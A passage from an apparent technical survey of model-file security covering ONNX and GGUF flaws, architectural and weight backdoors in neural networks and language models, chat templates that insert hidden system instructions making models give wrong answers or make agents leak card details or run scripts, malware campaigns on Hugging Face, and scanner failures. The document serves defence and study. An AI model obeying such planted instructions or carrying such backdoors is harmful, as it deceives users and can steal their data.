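A third flaw affected saving models. OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026), published in August, describes an attacker who can already write to the folder where the victim will save a model. The attacker places a link there in advance, and ONNX follows it and adds data to another file, such as the list of keys accepted for remote login. Version 1.21.0 also fixed this. The flaw is less serious for people who download models, since the attacker normally needs access to the same machine.

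Runtimes from other developers may have their own code for finding external data, and updating the ONNX library doesn't change that code. A loader can avoid the problem by accepting only models that keep everything in one file, or by reading the external files itself from a fixed list.

### Memory-safety bugs in runtimes

ONNX defines what each operator should calculate, but every runtime has to implement well over a hundred of them, usually in C++ for speed. The `Gather` operator, for example, picks rows from a table by index, so its implementation can have the same bug as a carelessly written embedding module. The ONNX standard treats an index beyond the end of the table as an error, but only the runtime can enforce this.

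The same file may therefore be dangerous in one runtime and harmless in another, and a user's safety depends on updates to the runtime, no matter which tool created the file.

### Loops and enormous tensors

The connections in an ONNX graph can't form a cycle, but the `Loop` operator contains a second graph and runs it repeatedly. The number of repetitions can depend on the model's input. A file can also omit both the number and the stopping condition, and the loop then never ends. No method can calculate in advance how much computation every such graph will need, for the same reason that no method can for every Python program.

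A graph can exhaust a computer's memory without using a loop. The `ConstantOfShape` operator creates a tensor of any requested size, filled with a single value. With just two numbers, a file can specify a tensor with a million rows and a million columns, which takes up 4 TB as 32-bit floats.

Both features are part of the standard, so an update won't remove them. A strict loader could reject `Loop` and require every tensor's shape to be known before the model runs. Many image classifiers would be unaffected, because they perform the same calculation on every image.

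### A backdoor made of permitted operators

An architectural backdoor is one that an attacker builds into the structure of the network. In the digit network, an attacker could add a branch that works as follows:

1. A few nodes compare the image with a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. They produce 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it isn't.
2. Another node multiplies the result by a list of ten numbers, with 1,000 in the position for the digit 7 and zeros elsewhere.
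3. A last node adds the ten products to the network's ordinary scores.

If the trigger is absent, the branch adds only zeros and the scores don't change. Testing on ordinary images therefore can't reveal the backdoor, however many are used. If the trigger is present, the network classifies any image as a 7.

HiddenLayer (2024) named this technique ShadowLogic and demonstrated it on three ONNX models. In ResNet, an image classifier, the added branch checked for pure red pixels, and in all ten published examples a red square made the model classify the picture as a tench, a kind of fish. HiddenLayer also modified YOLO, which finds objects in video, so that it stopped reporting a person whenever it detected a person and a cup together. The model's own detections trigger this backdoor, so an attacker could activate it by holding a cup in front of a camera.

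The third model was Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. A trigger word in the prompt made it write a sentence that HiddenLayer had chosen. This took more work, because a language model produces one token at a time and receives the full prompt only at the first step. The added nodes therefore stored a marker in the model's cache, where it keeps information about earlier tokens, to record that the backdoor was active and which token to produce next.

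A separate paper, *ShadowLogic*, describes a method that uses a trigger phrase to switch off the safeguards of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. When the phrase appears, the graph adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal values, which makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The method succeeded over 60% of the time.

### Whether retraining removes it

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first architectural backdoor. The backdoor connects the input image directly to a layer near the end of an image classifier, through a detector for a 3-by-3 checkerboard. The detector multiplies a quantity that is large near white pixels by one that is large near black pixels, so the product is large only where both occur close together. The product then overwhelms the layer's normal values.

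On a test with ten classes, the classifier was right on 80.2% of clean images and 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then erased all the weights and retrained the network on photographs of celebrities. As expected, this removed two backdoors that other researchers had designed to hide in the weights, but the architectural backdoor survived. In the published examples, the network identified everyone as Will Smith.

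The backdoor survived training because neither the detector nor its connection to the later layer contains any trainable weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that this is essential, since the rest of the network can learn to cancel out a backdoor that sometimes activates by accident during training. However, the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the model gave. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the technique to arbitrary triggers.

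ShadowLogic changes the final scores directly, so the attacker can choose the answer. In *Persistent Backdoors*, a HiddenLayer study, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) tested whether ShadowLogic survives fine-tuning. They used a small network that detects people in images, with a red square as the trigger. To compare ShadowLogic with a backdoor trained into the weights, they fine-tuned both versions on clean data.

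| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Attacker's result on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Backdoor in the weights, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu report that fine-tuning more than halved the effect of the backdoor in the weights. But the first row shows that even a network with no backdoor gives the attacker's result 36.2% of the time by mistake, so fine-tuning had apparently removed the backdoor altogether. Fine-tuning did not affect ShadowLogic, which also survived conversion to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference. The test used one small network, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues' explanation applies to any network whose added branch has no trainable weights.

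A more reliable way to remove an architectural backdoor is to discard the graph and load the weights into an architecture from a trusted library, which doesn't contain the attacker's branch. For the same reason, formats that select a complete architecture by name, as Transformers does with `qwen3`, are safer against this attack. A format that lets suppliers combine small vetted modules can permit such a backdoor, as ONNX does.

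### Leaks between users in one batch

A server often processes several users' requests together, as a batch, to make better use of its hardware. Each user's result should depend only on their own input. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) that a few extra operators in an ONNX graph can make one user's result depend on another user's input.

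The attacker publishes the modified model, waits for someone to put it on a server, and then sends a request that begins with a trigger such as `@@get`. The added nodes copy another user's reply into the attacker's place in the batch. A second trigger replaces the other user's reply with the attacker's. A third steers the other user's reply, for example towards a refusal. In the best configurations, steering made three language models repeat that user's private prompt in 93% to 100% of trials.

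The server returns the stolen text as the answer to an ordinary request, and the graph never opens a file or a connection. A sandbox around the runtime would therefore not stop the attack. However, the attacker can't choose the victim, because the server controls which requests share a batch.

Unlike most backdoors, this one has a defence that can prove its absence. Küchler and colleagues built a checker that numbers the users in a batch and works through the graph without running the model. For each value, it records the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced it. A value that depends on users 2 and 5 gets the numbers 2 and 5, and the two numbers for anything calculated from it are at least that far apart. If an output's two numbers differ, the graph may mix users' data. If both match the user who should receive the output, it depends on no other user's data.

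The researchers applied the checker to 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks and found possible leaks in 269. The possible leaks came from a standard operator, `DynamicQuantizeLinear`, which stores numbers at lower precision and chooses the scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. One user's data can therefore slightly affect another's result. This effect was unintentional and may be hard to exploit.

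The other 1,050 files received neither verdict. The checker needs fixed tensor shapes and a rule for every operator in the graph, and some models don't process batches. A proof covers only the input sizes tested, so a backdoor could activate at a different size. Companies would need to check every size they use, but no model took longer than 30 minutes to check.

### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker can change a model's weights without changing its graph. The usual method is to train the network on mislabeled examples that contain a trigger, but editing the weights directly is quicker. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack that alters one weight tensor in an image classifier, without any training, to make it mislabel a chosen group of images. The attack succeeded for 38.2% of those images. It also reduced the classifier's overall accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, which a careful user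 might notice, but the graph would look normal.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Its two kinds of result differ in how much the person looking for the backdoor can see.

The first attack works on any classifier, but assumes that the user can only send inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce a valid signature. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ.

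In an ONNX file, the backdoor's signature check would be a visible extra branch in the graph, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Inspecting the graph could therefore expose the backdoor, but testing would not, because even someone with the whole file could not work out an input that activates it.

The second kind of result assumes that the user can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network honestly. Adding the pattern to an input changes the network's answer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from one without the pattern, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For networks that use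 cosine functions (the "random Fourier features" method), these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks that use ReLU, the problem is finding a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data.

Modern language models have many layers, all of which are trained, so the second result does not show that their weights can contain undetectable backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether further training would remove these backdoors.

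Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that the secret in the lattice-based construction gives the attacker no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the backdoor does.

Their own construction works for deep networks. An attacker with the secret can change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could hide a dangerous input from a system meant to detect it. Others provably lack this advantage, again assuming lattice problems are hard. The backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help tell them apart.

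The construction requires a first layer with fixed random weights that shrinks the input considerably. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Image data can meet the last condition, but few popular networks meet the first. The theory therefore rules out a detector that works for every network, but it does not show that detection is hopeless for the networks people normally download.

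Practical detectors find many known backdoors in weights. Some of these detectors are trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks. *ArcGen* (2025) reports that such detectors become much less accurate on architectures missing from their training examples, and proposes a method that reduces this problem. New architectures appear constantly, so a detector's published accuracy may not apply to the model a user wants to check.

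### What inspecting the graph can find

An ONNX file contains the model's whole graph, so a user can display the graph in a viewer such as Netron. The digit network should have three nodes in a row, so a second branch from the image to the scores would be easy to see. Scanners automate this search. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists suspicious structures such as paths that run only under specific conditions and connections that bypass important calculations.

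Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any network with a direct path from the input to the output. That rule would catch their backdoor, but not one like HiddenLayer's YOLO backdoor, whose trigger comes from the model's detections. Harmless models also contain branches and conditions, so a scanner can't reject every model that has them.

Protect AI's scanner has flagged ONNX files on Hugging Face, including `SoccerTwos.onnx`, as containing architectural backdoors. These detections may be false alarms. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the backdoors.

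People are not good at spotting these backdoors either, at least in source code. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hid a detector in the PyTorch code of models that process both images and text. An `if` statement that looks for the trigger would be conspicuous, so they used ordinary arithmetic. If *z* is the number of a token in the prompt and *t* is the number of the trigger token, the code calculates

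sigmoid(100 × (0.5 − |*z* − *t*|)).

When the two numbers match, the result is sigmoid(50), or practically 1. Otherwise they differ by at least 1, and the result is at most sigmoid(−50), or practically 0. ONNX has standard operators for all of these steps, so an ONNX graph could contain the same detector.

Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models. Before they were warned about backdoors, most preferred the backdoored version of each. After learning that a backdoor might be present, they had five more minutes to look for it. One person found it in one model, and nobody found it in the other. The group was small and the time was short, but the participants had only four files to read, and a real review would cover far more code.

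A third option is to monitor the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how much the internal values changed from layer to layer on normal inputs, then flagged inputs with unusual patterns. This caught all 500 triggered prompts for one model, with false alarms on 2.6% of normal prompts, and 92.4% for the other, with false alarms on 9.9%. Such a monitor can detect nothing until someone uses the trigger, but it can then help identify the trigger.

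Inspecting an ONNX file cannot reveal a backdoor that is added during compilation. "ImpNet: Imperceptible and blackbox-undetectable backdoors in compiled neural networks" describes an attack in which a malicious compiler inserts a hidden branch while converting the graph into machine code, leaving the ONNX file itself clean.

### Which properties ONNX provides

The table assumes that the model uses only standard operators and that the ONNX library includes the fixes in version 1.21.0.

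| Property | ONNX |
|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | Yes by design. Code can run only through a bug, or through a custom operator library that the user registers. |
| No outside effects when run | Yes. The operators can't use files or the network, although a backdoor can pass data between users in a batch. |
| Memory safety | Dependent on the runtime, which has to check the values that each operator receives. |
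| Bounded cost | No. A graph can contain endless loops and enormous tensors, unless the loader refuses them. |
| Known origin | No. The format does not verify who published the file. |
| Expected behaviour | No. Both the graph and the weights can contain a backdoor. |

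## GGUF files and the templates inside them

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on a personal computer. A single file holds the weights, the hyperparameters, the tokenizer and the chat template, and the loader supplies the code for the architecture. The format is therefore mostly declarative, but it has two weak points. Most programs that load GGUF files rely on C or C++ code, in which researchers have found many memory-safety bugs. The chat template is a small program that runs on every prompt, and a malicious one can give the model instructions that the user never sees. In November 2026, a researcher found attackers using such templates on Hugging Face.

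### The layout of a file

Georgi Gerganov introduced GGUF in August 2023 for llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary hardware. Ollama, LM Studio and many other programs use llama.cpp. By April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). The format is popular because it can hold quantized weights, which use fewer bits each. The 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model takes up roughly 0.85 GB at 4 bits per weight and 3.4 GB at 16 bits.

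A file has four parts, the first of which SonarSource (2025) sets out field by field:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries, in 24 bytes |
| Metadata | Named values, including the architecture's name, the hyper-parameters, the vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, dimensions, number type and position of each tensor |
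| Weights | The numbers themselves, starting at a multiple of 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another alignment |

To build the network, llama.cpp first reads the metadata entry `general.architecture` and looks up its value in the program's own list of architectures. If the value isn't on the list, loading stops. Otherwise, llama.cpp reads the architecture's hyper-parameters. For `llama`, these include `llama.context_length`, the amount of text the model can handle at once. The program's own code arranges the operations and finds each tensor by name.

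A GGUF file selects from a module list in which every module is a complete architecture. An attacker can choose an architecture and its settings, but can't name a Python function or add a hidden branch to the network, which ONNX allows. The loader still has to correctly handle the numbers the attacker supplies.

### A size calculation that wraps around

A GGUF loader reserves many blocks of memory whose sizes it calculates from numbers in the file. If a calculated size is too small, the data won't fit in the block, and C and C++ don't normally stop a program from going past the end.

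ggml-org's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), an advisory from the organisation that maintains llama.cpp, gives an example. A file declares a tensor of 32-bit numbers with the dimensions 1,024 × 1,024 × 4,398,046,511,105. The last dimension is 2⁴² + 1, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the tensor | 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × (2⁴² + 1) | 2⁶² + 2²⁰ |
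| Bytes needed, at four per number | 4 × (2⁶² + 2²⁰) | 2⁶⁴ + 2²², or about 18 exabytes |
| Bytes according to llama.cpp | 2⁶⁴ + 2²², minus 2⁶⁴ | 2²², or about 4 MB |

The program stored the size in bytes as a 64-bit number, which can be no larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1. Anything bigger wraps around to zero and continues from there, so 2⁶⁴ + 2²² was stored as 2²². The loader checked how many numbers the tensor contained, and 2⁶² + 2²⁰ was within its limit, but it didn't check the number of bytes, which is four times as large.

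llama.cpp could therefore reserve 4 MB for a tensor that it believed to be vastly bigger. When it later processed the tensor, it would access memory beyond the end of the block. Such a mistake often just crashes the program, but a skilled attacker may be able to overwrite something important, such as the address of a function that the program will call next, and so run arbitrary code. The flaw became CVE-2026-33298, and build b7824 fixes it.

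A loader can avoid the problem by dividing before it multiplies. The largest 64-bit number divided by four is just under 2⁶², and the tensor has more elements than that, so the loader can reject the file without multiplying. Each dimension in the example is a valid number by itself. Keys and Yuen describe this in *AI Security at Scale* as a general problem with model files, since a loader can accept every field and still miss a dangerous relationship between them.

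### Recent flaws in llama.cpp and Ollama

The newest llama.cpp flaw, CVE-2026-137567, affects an optional server for spreading a model's work over several machines and doesn't involve model files. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that if another computer sends this server a request to copy data to a tensor with no elements, the server skips a size check and can write to the wrong part of memory. The developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the flaw became public.

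In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera described ten other flaws in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*. The two most serious affect llama.cpp's web server, which can unload an idle model to save memory. If it does this while a request is still using the model's vocabulary, the server reads memory it has already released, which may now contain something else. Another flaw is an overflow in the code that restores a saved session. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), it affects builds b4882 to b9058, and the attacker needs write access to the folder of saved sessions.

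Tokarev and Itach could not complete the usual disclosure process with llama.cpp's developers. Five of the ten flaws, including both web server flaws, had no fix when they checked on 1 June, so they published their own patches.

Ollama's most widely reported flaw starts with a GGUF file. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes a file that declares more data for a tensor than it contains. When Ollama quantizes the model, it reads past the end of the real data and saves the extra bytes as weights, which may include access keys or other users' conversations. The attacker then makes Ollama upload the new model to a server they control and recovers the secrets. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers. Version 0.17.1 fixes it.

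Downloading a malicious model would not leak anything this way unless someone also quantized it and sent the result to the attacker. The main danger is to servers that let strangers upload models.

CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a nearly identical flaw, CVE-2026-5757, and states that no patch was available on 22 April. The two entries may well concern the same mistake. Ollama's quantization code is written in Go, a memory-safe language that normally prevents a program from reading outside a block of memory, but the code used `unsafe.Slice`, which bypasses that protection.

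Some reports of flaws are unreliable. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists six problems that an AI agent from Nous Research found in the GGUF readers and published the same day. Some are plausible, such as a 1 GiB limit on a single piece of text, which could let a file use up a computer's memory. But the test file for the supposedly most serious problem records a 17-character field name as 16 characters long. A loader would misread everything after the name, so the test as published shouldn't reach the flaw.

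Errors in reading GGUF files have also returned after a fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes an overflow that made llama.cpp reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of that memory. The developers had fixed a similar overflow in the same function in 2025 but missed some cases, which build b8146 fixes. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, reports earlier bugs that the developers patched in January 2024, six days after learning of them.

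Given this record, researchers will probably find more such flaws, so users should keep their loader up to date.

### What a chat template does

A chat model is trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with special markers that show who wrote each message. A chat template converts a list of messages into that layout. It typically goes through the messages in order, writing a speaker marker and then the text for each one, and finishes with the marker that opens the model's reply.

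Some templates also switch on a reasoning mode or describe the tools a model can use, so they need conditions and loops. Most authors write templates in Jinja, a language that programmers also use to generate web pages. A GGUF file stores the template as text in its metadata, under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`.

A template should only be able to turn messages into a prompt. An attacker can abuse it by putting harmful text in the prompt or, if the software that runs the template allows it, by accessing something other than text.

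### Templates that escape into Python

Jinja's standard engine is a Python library, and a template can look up the attributes of the objects it receives. An attacker can follow these attributes from object to object to reach a function that runs system commands, much as `getattr` allows in a pickle file. Jinja has a sandboxed mode that blocks the dangerous attributes.

llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, originally ran templates without the sandbox. A GGUF file could therefore run arbitrary Python code, even though the format itself has no means of storing Python objects. This flaw, CVE-2024-34359, became public in May 2024, and version 0.2.72 fixed it.

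In April 2026 the same mistake came to light in SGLang, a program for serving models to many users. CERT/CC traces the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, to SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. The function ran the template in Jinja's ordinary mode, so a reranking request triggered the attacker's code. The security researcher Stuart Beck discovered the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT/CC received no response from SGLang's developers and knew of no patch at the time, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

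C++ programs avoid this particular attack. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that they run templates in a restricted engine without Python, so a template has no Python functions to reach.

### Templates that add hidden instructions

A sandbox can't prevent a template from adding text to the prompt, because that is what templates are for. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines each to ordinary templates. The new lines check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, they insert an instruction at the start of the system message, which models treat as the most authoritative part of the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt is identical to the one the original template would have produced. The user sees nothing unusual in the chat window, and the model's weights are unchanged.

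The researchers tested this on 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each combination of template (original or altered) and prompt (with or without the trigger). Accuracy averaged 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with both the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone made almost no difference. The wrong answers were fluent, and one model confidently named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

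The larger Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models were more vulnerable, as the table shows. But of the two Mistral models, the smaller was more vulnerable. The backdoor reduced accuracy to 2.6% in the 7-billion-weight model but only to 29.2% in the 8-billion-weight one.

| Model | Accuracy normally | Accuracy with the backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 97.2% | 0.2% |
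| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion weights | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 89.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion weights | 93.8% | 4.6% |

Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones better, but say they did not establish the cause. The most resistant model, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

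In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, they did so in 90% of answers when told to make the address visible, 81% when told to put it in an invisible comment, and 67% when told to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger.

The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The attack's success rate differed from the rate on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected, since all four engines run the template and give the model the same text.

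Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the model is an agent that can use a browser or a command line. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 trials on two collections of agent tasks. On the first, AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in 60.9% of triggered trials with Mistral 8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B, but in no more than 0.8% of trials without the trigger. With Qwen3 8B, the attacker succeeded in only 19.2% of triggered trials. The attack often failed because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning.

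The defences in these tests were designed for malicious text in emails and web pages, and most had little effect on an instruction in the system message. One defence reduced the attack success rate for Mistral 8B on the second collection from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing ordinary tasks.

In a separate demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock online shop. The attack was triggered when the card number and security code fields appeared on the checkout page, so the user didn't have to type any particular phrase. In all four trials, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on models that classify text, in which the template also adds an instruction to the system message.

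### Checking or replacing the template

A backdoor in a template is easier to find than one in the weights, because anyone can read the text. A user can compare the template in a GGUF file with the one the model's original developer published. The comparison gives false alarms when a company has customised its template for a good reason. An attacker can encode the trigger phrase so that simple searches miss it, but the extra lines would still show up in a comparison.

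The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 different templates. A team could review that many by hand and then check only new ones. Users can also avoid the embedded template by using llama.cpp's option to load a reviewed template from a separate file.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio's developers in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio's developers replied that users are responsible for the models they download. TensorFlow's developers take a similar position on SavedModel, but they warn users plainly that a model is a program. People who download a GGUF file have less reason to expect it to contain a program, so a similar warning would be useful.

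### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held GGUF files. Five were malicious, came from two accounts, and had 2,428 downloads by the following day.

An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which together accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the attack worked:

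1. The attacker appended a Windows program to each GGUF file, after the last tensor. Loaders read only the positions listed in the tensor table, so the model worked normally. The chat template was still clean at this stage.
2. On 26 November, two to four days after the uploads, the attacker replaced the templates. The new ones told the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line.
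3. If the user ran the command, it searched for the largest GGUF file in their personal folders, copied the hidden program out of it and started it.

The program could steal passwords from browsers, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. In one of the two models, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. People who downloaded the models before 26 November have the program on their disk but not the template containing the request to run it.

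The other account, timdedid, published three models without a hidden program. Their template added a fake system instruction whenever the user's message contained the words "What is". The instruction told an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it out of sight. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

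Both campaigns got around the loader's protections by persuading a user or an agent to run a command. Loading the model was not enough to infect a computer.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, confirmed some of the details. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of a timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads. Its cryptographic fingerprint matched a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. KIberblick also objected to the headline's "2400+ victims", because one person can download a file several times and many downloaders never run the command. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. KIberblick and ThreatRoundup both relied on Düzgün for their descriptions of the hidden program, so neither independently confirms what it does.

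Five malicious repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. A scan can miss a template that disguises its instructions, so the true number could be higher, but the result suggests such attacks were still rare.

### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF loader could detect an appended program by comparing the file's length with the position where the last tensor ends, as shown in the tensor table, allowing for a few bytes of padding. llama.cpp and LM Studio ignored the extra data. Düzgün published a tool, gguf-radar, that detects it and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights.

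Safetensors already requires a file to end where its last tensor ends, so a loader would refuse a weights file with a program appended. That rule would have stopped Mir2k from hiding the program there, but the attacker could have put it in another file in the repository or on a website and changed the command to match.

The length check also wouldn't stop a poisoned template. In a repository that uses safetensors, the template is in a separate text file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, which the safetensors loader never reads. The timdedid attack needed only the template, so it would work just as well with safetensors weights.

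### Which properties GGUF provides

The table assumes that the loader has no known unpatched flaws and runs templates in a sandbox or a restricted engine.

| Property | GGUF |
|---|---|
| No code execution on loading | Yes by design. The file can only select an architecture that the loader already has, but a memory-safety bug could still let it run code. |
| No outside effects when run | Yes, as far as the model and template are concerned. An agent or a user may still act on the text that the model produces. |
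| Memory safety | Dependent on the loader. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in llama.cpp and Ollama. |
| Bounded cost | No. A file can declare very large sizes, and a template can contain nested loops, unless the loader limits both. |
| Known origin | No. The format does not verify who published the file or its template. |
| Expected behaviour | No. Both the template and the weights can contain a backdoor. |

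## Scanning, signing and isolating models

No format described so far can prove who published a model or that it behaves as described, and several let a file run code. Scanning, signing and isolation reduce some of these risks. A scanner looks for signs of an attack before anyone loads the model, but it can miss attacks and often raises false alarms. A signature proves who published the files and that nobody has changed them, but a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model. Isolation limits what an attack can reach and is the only one of the three that helps against an unknown attack, but it is easy to set up badly.

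### How scanners work

Most scanners compare a file with a list of known dangers. A pickle scanner reads the opcodes without executing them, collects the names of the functions and classes the file imports, and checks them against a blocklist or an allowlist. Scanners for other formats look for features such as Lambda layers in Keras files. Antivirus programs search for patterns from known malware.

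Hugging Face checks every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV and the pickle scanner PickleScan, and the companies Protect AI and JFrog contribute their own scanners. The site displays the most severe verdict. By April 2025, according to Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

A function's name often doesn't show what a file uses it for. `getattr`, for example, appears in both harmless models and attacks. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models from public hubs, examined the 565 that at least one scanner flagged, and found that only eight were malicious. When over 98% of warnings are false, users will probably learn to ignore them.

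A scanner also has to find the pickle program before checking it. The joblib library can load pickle files compressed in several ways. Ali and Case tested the four scanners on five compressed files, and none detected an attack in any of them. As with the Diffusers flaws, the check and the loader treated the same file differently.

Qin and colleagues found another gap in scanning. A pickle program can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table so that a harmless-looking number refers to a function that runs system commands. PickleScan flagged the files that did this, but the scanner ModelScan missed them all and Fickling couldn't process them.

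Some attacks need no such tricks. One Hugging Face repository supposedly contained a Qwen2 model, which would need about 300 MB of weights, but its model file was only 10.2 kB. The file gave an outsider a command line on the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners detected it.

### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their exploits for six Keras and skops flaws to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not disguise the files, each of which opened a command line. For comparison, they uploaded Keras models with a malicious Lambda layer, a harmless one or none.

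PickleScan and ClamAV detected none of the malicious files. The table shows the other two scanners' verdicts and the label that users saw.

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | | | |
| Keras, program-launching function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, turns safe mode off | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| Keras, Lambda layer in an `.h5` file | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
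| Keras, Lambda layer in a `.keras` file | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, reaches built-in functions through a method | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, disguises a call to `operator` | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file named `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Keras, Lambda layer in an `.h5` file | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, Lambda layer in a `.keras` file | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
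| Keras, no Lambda layer, `.h5` file | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, `.keras` file | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The two skops exploits received the label "Safe" because no scanner supported the format. A label such as "not scanned" would have been accurate. JFrog also wrongly reported malicious code in the harmless Lambda layers.

PickleScan missed the disguised pickle file because it relied on the file's extension. It flagged the same file when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but not when it ended in `.skops`, `.json` or `.keras`. Protect AI caught the first exploit using new rules, and Hugging Face had used that flaw as an example when it announced them. An attacker who used the flaw before it became public might have gone unnoticed.

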